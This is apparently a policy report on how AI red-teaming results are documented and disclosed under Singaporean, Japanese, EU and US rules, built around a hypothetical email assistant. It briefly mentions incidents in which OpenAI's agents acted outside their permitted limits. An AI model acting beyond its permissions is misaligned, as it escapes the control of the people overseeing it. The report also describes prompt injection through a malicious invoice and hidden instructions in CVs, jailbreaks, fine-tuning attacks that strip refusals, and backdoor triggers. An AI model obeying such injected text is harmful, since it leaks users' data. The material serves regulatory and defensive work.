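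Using red-teaming results for regulation may also change what people are willing to write down. Feffer and Sinha cite Wood and Duggan's older argument that treating red teaming as an audit can make people share less about possible weaknesses. A developer who expects a penalty for every finding also has a reason to order an easier test. Neither paper measures how often either effect occurs with AI products.

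### Why testers withhold working attacks

A software company that discloses a flaw can usually release a patch that removes it, but a fix for a prompt injection is often partial, and the same attack may work on other systems. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, one attack template worked on nine models with small changes. Publishing the text of the malicious invoice could therefore endanger users of other companies' assistants.

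If the details of an attack are withheld, other researchers can't check the finding or use the attack to test their own defences. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* publishes tables that keep the counts but replace the names of undisclosed weaknesses with anonymous labels, and it controls access to the private code, patches and logs. Outsiders can recalculate the tables but can't easily rerun the attacks, as the paper acknowledges.

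Feffer and Sinha propose that red teams answer a set of questions about each exercise, including who will have access to the reports, when and why, and what justifies withholding or delaying any details. For the email assistant, the maker could withhold the attack text from the public and let an outside tester examine it under a confidentiality agreement. If no outsider can examine it, everyone else has to trust the maker's account of the result.

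### Guidance from Singapore and Japan

IMDA published version 1.0 of its voluntary Starter Kit in January 2026, after a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. The kit recommends setting thresholds early, running each test more than once, looking at the average, best and worst scores, and retesting. When a model judges the results, the kit also encourages having people review a sample of its verdicts.

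The kit covers data leaks and indirect prompt injection, but version 1.0 is mainly for applications that produce text, such as question-answering and summarising tools. IMDA leaves methods for agents to later versions. The maker of the email assistant could use the kit's advice on thresholds and judges but would have to add its own record of tool calls, permissions and approvals.

IMDA lists the model provider's tests among the things that can inform an estimate of likelihood, but AISI Japan stresses that even a secure, well-tested external model doesn't guarantee that the application built on it is secure. Both can be right, so an application maker that cites its provider's results should record them separately from its own.

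The Japan AI Safety Institute's guidance divides red-teaming into three stages: planning and preparation, planning and conducting attacks, and reporting and developing improvement plans. Its detailed annex lists a report of red-teaming results and a final report as separate documents, and a supplement contains examples. In March 2025 the institute added a worked exercise in which it attacked an application that retrieves documents before it answers. The institute explained each step and wrote the resulting documentation, which gives small companies a concrete example to copy.

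### What surveys of disclosure have found

Feffer and Sinha examined six red-teaming exercises from the early years of chatbots, including those for Bing Chat, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude. They found no standard procedure for reporting. Organisations had published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises, and the full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, from only one of those three. They usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what their expert teams cost, so readers could not compare the effort that went into each exercise.

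Leading model providers now publish attack success rates in their system cards, but makers of agents disclose much less about finished products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, or 56%. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30. Where the index found no information, the company may still have run a test and kept the result private.

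Academic papers have gaps too. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and found that 23 did not define harm, 23 took their definitions from earlier work, and only five developed their own.

The choice of judge can reverse a comparison. When the researchers applied two common automatic judges to the same responses, the measured attack success rate was higher for Llama 2 than for Llama 3 with one judge (4.4% versus 1.9%) and lower with the other (3.5% versus 7.7%). Only the second gap was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Human labels showed little difference between the models. A reader who doesn't know which judge a paper used can't tell whether its ranking reflects the models or the judge.

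### The AI Risk Quadrant

The AI Risk Quadrant, published on 3 June 2026, covers more products but does not test any of them. Neelou and colleagues scored 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage could follow and how strong their defences were. They reported that 83% of claimed defences were "not publicly verifiable". Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* describes these defences as lacking independent verification. Neelou, who leads the project, told the site that independent verification means evidence from public sources rather than a vendor's confidential documents.

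The 83% is therefore a share of points, and it does not mean that 83% of defences failed. Each agent can earn up to three points for each of five kinds of defence: input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, which sets out the method, the evidence limits the points:

- **Three points** require public evidence, such as published security research, code that anyone can inspect or a certificate that supports other evidence.
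- **Two points** are the most that a vendor's own technical documentation can earn.
- **One point** is the limit if assessors can only infer the defence from the product's design.

Neelou and colleagues found public evidence for only 17% of the points they awarded. They counted a strong defence as unverified if the vendor kept it secret, so the figure measures how much outsiders can check. The 17% also includes documented compliance with standards, which does not prove resistance to attack. They found almost no correlation between vendors' certificates and their agents' defences other than monitoring.

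A series of AI programs collected the public documents, scored the agents and checked the scores. People reviewed the results that the programs flagged and approved the final set. According to the method page, two assessors could score the same agent differently. The page describes confidence in the isolation scores as high because outsiders can examine a product's architecture. This is hard to reconcile with the report, which lists isolation among the defences that are hardest to verify.

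The scores apply to each product's default settings, so a defence that customers have to switch on doesn't count. For the email assistant, optional approval of outgoing mail would earn no credit, even at a firm that always uses it. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to score a product twice, first as shipped and then as the customer has configured it.

Adversa AI, a security company, leads the project with contributors from organisations including NIST, Cisco and OWASP. It calls the assessment independent, but it sells AI security and so benefits when buyers worry about weak defences. The project's front page, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, states that the assessment is not a penetration test, a hands-on audit or a certification.

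Neelou and colleagues want vendors to publish red-team results that show a defence actually blocks attacks. Under their scoring, published tests of a defence can raise its limit from two points to three. But a published attack that works on the product adds a point to the relevant risk factor, and having no published attacks doesn't lower it. A vendor that discloses its failures can therefore look riskier than one that has never let anybody test its product. They advise buyers to treat a lack of published attacks as a sign that nobody has looked for any.

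## What must model providers document for regulators?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to attack their own models, record how they did it and show the record to the authorities. By contrast, makers of AI agents largely decide for themselves what to publish about their tests.

The duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the legal text and its definitions. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The maker of the email assistant might rent a model of this kind.

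### Article 55 and the technical file

Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The testing is meant to identify and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The article doesn't set a minimum number of attempts or an acceptable attack success rate, and it doesn't describe the attacker.

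Providers record their tests in what the Act calls technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, this must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider keeps the documentation up to date and gives it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk.

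Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. For models with systemic risk, Section 2 of the annex adds further items, including a description of the measures used for adversarial testing and, separately, evaluation results. A provider could therefore describe its red team's methods in the first entry without mentioning which attacks succeeded, so an authority has to read both entries to learn whether the testing found anything.

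### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. Meta is not on the list. A provider that does not sign must still meet Article 55, but it has to show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

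*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But the chapter gives much more detail than the Act about what a provider should test and write down. The main document it requires is the Model Report, which a signatory prepares for each model before placing it on the market.

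### Testing the model with its tools and safeguards

Appendix 3.2 of the chapter covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. The provider must at least match the skills of the attackers in its own risk scenarios. It must also test the model with tools and surrounding software equivalent to those it expects people to use. These include integrations the provider plans or is considering. They can also include integrations customers already use with similar models, if the provider knows about them and can't rule out the same use of the new model.

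A provider that knows its customers build email assistants therefore can't rely on pasting malicious invoices into a chat window to test its model. It would have to give the model tools for searching and sending mail if those tools mattered to one of its risk scenarios. But the tools only have to be equivalent to the customer's, so the provider can use a simulation without testing the customer's actual product, including its filters and permissions. A simulation that only loosely matches the product could give misleading results, because a model's security also depends on the software around it.

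Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test its safeguards "under adversarial pressure" and consider how well they work, whether anyone has got around them and how likely they are to become less effective. The more the provider relies on a safeguard, the more testing it needs. For example, if a model can write dangerous malware and the provider argues that the risk is acceptable because a filter blocks such requests, the filter needs thorough testing. It would need much less if the model couldn't write the malware in the first place.

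The appendix gives two examples of adversarial pressure: jailbreaks, and fine-tuning attacks, in which an attacker trains the model further to remove its refusals. It does not mention indirect prompt injection, but the examples are not meant to be exhaustive. The appendix requires state-of-the-art techniques, which the chapter defines as going beyond accepted best practice, but it does not explicitly require new attacks written against the particular safeguard. CAISI's hijacking tests showed that old attacks can badly understate the risk, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask whether a provider had written new ones.

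The chapter also sets a general standard of rigour for evaluations, which should measure what they claim to measure, provide evidence about behaviour outside the test and be reproducible by others. Suggested ways to demonstrate this include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, measuring agreement between human labellers and keeping test data out of training. These practices would fix many of the problems with attack success rates, but providers can choose other evidence instead.

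### Who does the testing

Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluators have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that includes the model's internal activity and its gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. It can also include a version with the fewest safeguards, which helps testers tell a robust model from a weak one behind a good filter. Because this access is required only "as appropriate", its extent is open to dispute. A provider may consider the risk that wider access poses to the model's security, but it must then protect the model during the tests.

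The evaluators also need information such as the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), relevant training data and earlier test results. Samwald and colleagues say that, for most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. That is twice the ten working days allowed for the email assistant.

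The provider's own team isn't enough. Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified external evaluators who do not depend on the provider financially or in other ways. There are two exceptions:

- The model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- The provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

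The provider may not store or analyse the external evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission. This makes it harder for the provider to train the model on the evaluators' attacks and then report that the attacks no longer work. But the provider still chooses the evaluators, so the Model Report has to explain the choice.

Outside testing continues after release. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the chapter's rules, for instance on protecting users' data. It also may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Application makers can read the published findings,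 whereas the Model Report may stay confidential.

### What goes into the Model Report

The provider has to explain in the report why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report also includes:

- how the provider intends the model to prioritise different kinds of instructions, and the system prompt
- uncertainties and assumptions about how customers will build the model into their products
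- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods of elicitation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- the safeguards and their limitations
- the access and resources that internal and external testers received.

The intended order of priority among instructions helps in judging prompt injection. If the provider has written that text from a tool should never override the user's request, the model broke its specification when it followed the malicious invoice. Without that statement, the provider could claim that the model was only following instructions.

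Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let the AI Office see what a typical test looked like and whether the scoring made sense. Five samples are far too few to check a low attack success rate. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, five samples will contain no successful attack about 97.5% of the time. Even if 20% succeed, they will contain none about a third of the time. At the 0.5% rate, the office would need roughly 600 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a successful attack.

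The measure also requires the provider to include the full record of any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and to supply a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks. The office should therefore ask for more samples, along with the attacks that came closest to working, when a report gives a success rate near zero and includes five ordinary failures.

Under Measure 7.4, the provider must include any available report from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication. If there were no external evaluators, the provider must show that one of the two exceptions applied.

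The provider sends the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact it only where national security law requires. If the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it has to send an interim version without delay. The interim version contains the justification for going ahead but not the detailed test results, so the model may be on the market for about three weeks before the office can check the justification against the results.

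### When the report has to change

A Model Report can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. Such grounds include a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems, access to additional tools, a serious incident with a similar model, and new developments that make the old evaluations less relevant to real use.

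A new integration doesn't automatically require the provider to update its documentation. If one software company connects the model to mailboxes, the provider may not know, and its argument that the risk is acceptable probably still holds. That argument may no longer hold if thousands of companies let the model install software and send messages without approval.

When the provider itself makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or a more capable model will replace it within a month. The provider must keep a list of what changed and why, so the AI Office can follow how the reports have developed.

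### How far the rules reach into applications

The Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of models, not to finished AI systems, but Samwald and colleagues ask providers to consider the system and software around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A provider would therefore treat the email assistant as context when assessing the model, though the chapter does not require anyone to test the assistant itself.

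Signatories must always assess four specified risks:

- **Weapons:** the model helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contributes to accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

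An attack in which an invoice makes an assistant leak one firm's payroll file does not fall under any of these four risks. The chapter covers hijacking only through its list of sources of systemic risk, which includes the ability to use tools, access to tools, the level of human oversight, interactions with other AI systems and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails, but does not name prompt injection. A provider would have to consider prompt injection if it could lead to one of the four risks, for example if an injected email made every assistant built on the model install malware and forward the email to the user's contacts.

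Providers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the chapter's examples include privacy and critical infrastructure. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Somebody could argue for including a weakness shared by thousands of applications. But attackers can hijack weaker models too, often more easily, so a provider could reply that ordinary hijacking falls outside the definition. That reply is weaker where the damage depends on what a very capable model can do once an attacker controls it.

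The chapter therefore doesn't clearly require providers to report the prompt-injection rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish in their system cards. Those rates may be more useful to the catering firm than the results of the tests on weapons or loss of control that every signatory must run.

A model provider that also makes the product must monitor the model inside it after release. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. OpenAI's Atlas browser would seem to come under the AI Office, and the email assistant under a national authority.

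The office can also learn about an application through a serious incident. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning about that involvement. The final report must analyze the causes, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. It is less clear whether a leak at a single catering firm would be serious enough. An attack with no known victims, such as EchoLeak, would at most be a near miss, which the provider should consider in its risk assessment.

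### What the Commission can do

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine for a model provider at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The rules do not become enforceable for existing models until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

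The European Commission usually starts by requesting documents. Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows it to request the files drawn up under Articles 53 and 55 and any further information it needs to check compliance. In the request, the Commission must state the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that reported only its successful defences would therefore risk a fine if the Commission had asked for all results.

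If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access that the Commission requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can request access to the source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, at any level available to the provider's employees. It can also make the provider switch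 off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, so the provider can't watch the attacks and prepare for them.

An appointed expert must be independent of every AI provider, and the Commission looks at any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced red teams, because model providers are their main customers. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and has initial grounds to find an infringement.

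These powers would let the Commission's experts attack a model far more thoroughly than an outsider could, but they concern the model, not the applications built on it. Even with the weights, the experts would not learn whether the email assistant's sending tool accepts an address the employee never named.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the authorities, so he may have seen the requests.

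Accounts also differ on which companies had to answer which questions. According to Mondaq, one set of questions, about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, went to companies that the Commission has not named. Another set, about copyright and training data summaries, went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that the Commission is reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. If Mondaq is right about the 30 companies, we can infer little from that number about how many providers had to explain their red teaming.

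The Commission's tone hardened in September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted limits. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

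The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise. The Commission gave no details of the models it would test. As of 11 October, it was still reviewing the replies to its requests, and Arab48 notes that a request does not establish that a company broke the rules.

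Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. The maker of the email assistant could use this channel to report its provider for refusing to describe the model's known limitations.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the outside evaluators' role in them. The law does not require an independent audit. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a hijacked mailbox falls even further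 outside its scope than outside the EU Code's.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further on record-keeping. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the EU's Safety and Security chapter might shape expectations for frontier developers worldwide. A company that sells the same model in Europe and the United States has to do the European tests anyway.

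### Who can read the documents

The EU rules produce several documents about one model, and most of them go only to the authorities.

| Document | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Information for application makers | Companies that intend to build on the model | The provider must keep it available |
| Model Report | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later |
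| Detailed records of evaluations and safeguards | AI Office | On request, for at least 10 years after release |
| External evaluators' reports | AI Office, and anyone else if the evaluators publish | With the Model Report |
| Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Summary of the Model Report | Anyone | If publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

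The authorities must keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets. This may make providers more willing to hand over working attacks and details of failed safeguards, but it also means an application maker can't get this information from the AI Office.

The public summary contains only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. The provider can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

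The maker of the email assistant is entitled to enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own duties under the Act, subject to the provider's trade secrets. That might include a warning that the model sometimes follows instructions in retrieved text, but probably not the attacks that worked, the success rate with each kind of tool or the rules of the provider's filters. The maker can try to get these by contract. Samwald and colleagues encourage agreements to share such information, but the chapter does not oblige the provider to sign one.

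## What must application makers document for regulators?

The maker of the email assistant decides which tools the model can use and whose mail it can open, so the maker is better placed than the model provider to test those connections. The application's purpose mostly determines whether EU law requires the maker to record the results for a regulator.

### Is the application high-risk?

The EU AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6, an application can be high-risk for either of two reasons:

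- **It belongs to a regulated product.** EU product-safety law already requires an outside body to assess the product before sale, and the application is the product itself or a safety component of it. Annex I lists the laws, which cover medical devices, lifts and toys, among other things.
- **It has a sensitive use.** Annex III lists these uses, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control.

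Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software that serves only convenience or user assistance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that shuts off a gas oven when the flame goes out would be a safety component, but a chatbot that suggests recipes on the oven's screen would not.

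An application with a use listed in Annex III isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only sorts incoming documents into categories. This exception never covers applications that profile individuals. A maker that relies on the exception must write down its reasons and show them to an authority on request.

The Act classifies applications mainly by purpose, while the damage from a hijacked assistant depends on its tools and permissions. The email assistant can open the firm's payroll file, but it isn't high-risk because the Act doesn't list its use. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it has no tools.

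A customer can turn an ordinary application into a high-risk one. If the catering firm reconfigures the assistant to select staff, Article 25 may make the firm the provider of a high-risk system. The amended article requires the original maker to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the firm access for testing. But the maker has none of these obligations if it clearly specified that customers must not change the assistant into a high-risk system. A careful maker will put this prohibition in its terms, and a firm that ignores it could have to meet a provider's duties without the maker's documentation.

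### If the assistant is not high-risk

In that case, the AI Act does not specifically require the maker to test the email assistant against attack or keep a file of the results. The maker must still support its staff's understanding of AI and, in some cases, tell people that they are dealing with a machine or mark text as generated. A regulator could not learn from any of this whether an attack using a malicious invoice would succeed.

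Other laws fill part of the gap. Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, as appropriate to the risk. The payroll file contains personal data, so an authority investigating a leak can ask both the catering firm and the maker what they tested.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with software, goes further by requiring manufacturers, from December 2027, to test their products regularly and keep test reports in a technical file. The Act would cover the assistant if the maker sells it as an installed program backed by an online service, but probably not if customers only use it through a website. The maker may therefore have to keep test reports under this Act even though the other law's main duties don't apply to its product.

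### The duties for a high-risk application

Suppose the maker adds a feature that reads job applications in the mailbox and ranks the candidates. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and an applicant now has a reason to hide an instruction in a CV.

Article 9 requires a risk-management process that continues as long as the application is in use. The maker has to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the application before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

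The Act lets the maker choose the threshold. If the maker allows at most 1% of manipulated CVs to change the ranking, it needs to run about 300 independent tries without a ranking change to show with 95% confidence that the system meets that threshold, according to the rule of three.

Article 15 deals with the attacks themselves. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The maker's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

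- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a CV fits its general wording, because the job applicant is a third party who changes the application's output. A jailbreak by an employee fits less well, because the employee is an authorised user. A maker that reads the article narrowly could therefore decide not to test for attacks by its customers' own staff.

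Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't set a passing score either. Article 13 requires the maker to describe, in the instructions for use, the level of robustness and cybersecurity it has tested. The catering firm would therefore learn something about the results even if it never saw a test report.

Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk application also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that law. The European Commission's *Recital 77* says that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The maker could then do one security assessment for both laws, if it covers manipulated CVs as well as ordinary software faults.

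### What goes into the technical file

Article 11 requires the maker to write technical documentation before releasing the application and to keep that documentation up to date. It must show that the application meets the requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, as far as they apply to the system. The table shows what the maker might enter for its hiring feature.

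| Item in Annex IV | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Versions of the application and its software | Assistant 5.0 and the versions of the software it needs |
| Third-party tools and pre-trained systems | The rented model, and how the maker connected it to the mailbox |
| Human oversight | Who reviews the ranking, and what that person sees |
| Changes planned in advance | The move to the provider's next model, with the tests that must come first |
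| Validation and testing | Procedures, data and metrics; test logs; all test reports, signed and dated |
| Cybersecurity measures | The filter for hidden text; limits on the sending tool |
| Limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes | The model sometimes follows an instruction in a CV |
| Suitability of the metrics | Why the maker counts changed rankings per CV and not per try |
| Changes over the lifecycle | New tools, new instructions and new filters |
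| Standards | Those that the maker applied, or a detailed description of its own solutions |

The entry on testing is the most useful one for a regulator. It requires *all* test reports, so a maker that ran three exercises can't submit only the report from the one that went well. A responsible person must also sign each report, so someone in the company is accountable for it.

But Annex IV doesn't specify what a test report must contain. It doesn't require the maker to state the number of tries, the attacker's knowledge, or whether a fix survived new attacks. The maker could meet the literal wording with a signed page stating that the application passed. The Act's five-word entry on cybersecurity covers the measures in place, so the maker can list a filter there even if it stops very little. A regulator has to compare the testing and cybersecurity entries to find out whether anyone attacked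 the filter.

Smaller companies can give the same information on a simpler form, which the Commission has to design. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before sale, must accept it. Many application makers are small, so it will matter whether the form has room for test logs.

For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the maker checks its own compliance, and no outsider has to read the file before release. The maker keeps the file for ten years and hands it over when an authority asks. Model providers that follow the Code of Practice send their Model Reports to the AI Office without waiting for a request.

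### Does the Act require red teaming of high-risk systems?

Article 15 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act neither mention red-teaming nor require adversarial testing under another name, although the Act is commonly said to require it of application makers. The Act requires resilience to attack and documents that support it. The explicit duty to carry out adversarial testing is in Article 55, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

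Part of the confusion may come from guides that translate the law into checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into parts and matches each part with ways to verify it. For robustness to attacks, it lists only red teaming, based on an academic paper and an audit manual. The paper describes its mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, but a reader who sees only the table could easily mistake the suggestion for a legal duty.

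The 2026 amendments mention red teaming in connection with their ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance, but the recital does not require such testing.

A maker could still find it hard to show resilience without attacking its product. Some defences, such as code that stops the hiring feature from sending email, are simple enough to check in other ways. But the ranking depends on how the model processes a CV, and the maker can't learn much about that without testing it with manipulated CVs. Red teaming is therefore the obvious evidence for this part of the file, although the maker can choose the method and has to defend its choice.

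### When the duties start

Makers do not need an Annex IV file yet. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the original general date as 2 August 2026, so the deadline for the hiring feature is now 16 months later.

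One reason lawmakers gave for changing the Act was that technical standards were late. Without the change, companies would have had to prove they met Article 15 before the standard for doing so existed.

The Act generally applies to applications already on the market before the relevant date only after a significant change in their design. Whether it applies to the hiring feature will depend largely on whether switching to a new model counts as such a change.

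### What the maker can learn from the model provider

Article 53 entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model to information about it, and Annex XII lists the minimum. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, inputs and outputs. It must also explain how to integrate the model and give some information about the training data.

The list doesn't include evaluation results or adversarial testing, although providers of models with systemic risk keep documentation of both for the authorities. The application maker might therefore learn how much text the model can read at once but not how often it follows instructions hidden in that text.

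Article 25 gives the maker of a high-risk application a stronger claim to help from its suppliers. The maker must have a written agreement with them on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. The amended article names suppliers of AI models. It exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so the duty also covers a model that anyone can download. It is unclear from the article how a small company would get such an agreement from a developer it has never dealt with.

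The maker should use this agreement to obtain:

- the provider's attack success rates for tools like its own, with the conditions of the tests
- notice before the provider changes the model or its filters
- permission to attack the model through the application, which the provider's terms of use may otherwise restrict.

The maker of the ordinary email assistant has no such right, because this part of Article 25 covers only high-risk systems. The maker can ask for the same terms, but a large provider may refuse.

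### What the maker has to test from outside

An application maker without access to the model's parameters or training data can still test most of what an attacker would do to the product, but it needs the model provider's help to test for some of the weaknesses listed in Article 15.

| Weakness in Article 15 | What the maker can test itself | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Any training examples it added | Where the original training data came from |
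| Model poisoning | Odd behaviour on its own tasks | The model's origin, and any checks for hidden triggers |
| Inputs that cause errors | Manipulated CVs sent through the whole application | Results of attacks that used the model's parameters |
| Confidentiality attacks | Leaks of mail, files and the developer's instructions | Whether an outsider can extract training data |
| Model flaws | Failures that appear in the product | Known weaknesses |

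Model poisoning is the hardest of these to test from outside. The model could have been trained to misbehave only when the input contains a particular phrase, and a maker that doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it by trial. To be accurate, the technical file should say that the maker relies on the provider's assurance and note what the provider supplied to support it.

The maker has less excuse for not testing the parts it built. It can send manipulated CVs through the real mailbox connection, call each tool directly to see whether it enforces the employee's permissions, and check what the display loads. It can also repeat a fixed set of attacks every week to detect changes by the provider. If the attacks' success rate jumps from 2% to 20% from one week to the next and the maker has changed nothing, the provider probably caused the increase.

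### The draft standard prEN 18282

Companies usually show that they comply with EU product rules by following a harmonised standard. If the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product made to the standard meets the rules it covers. At the Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing a harmonised standard for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems.

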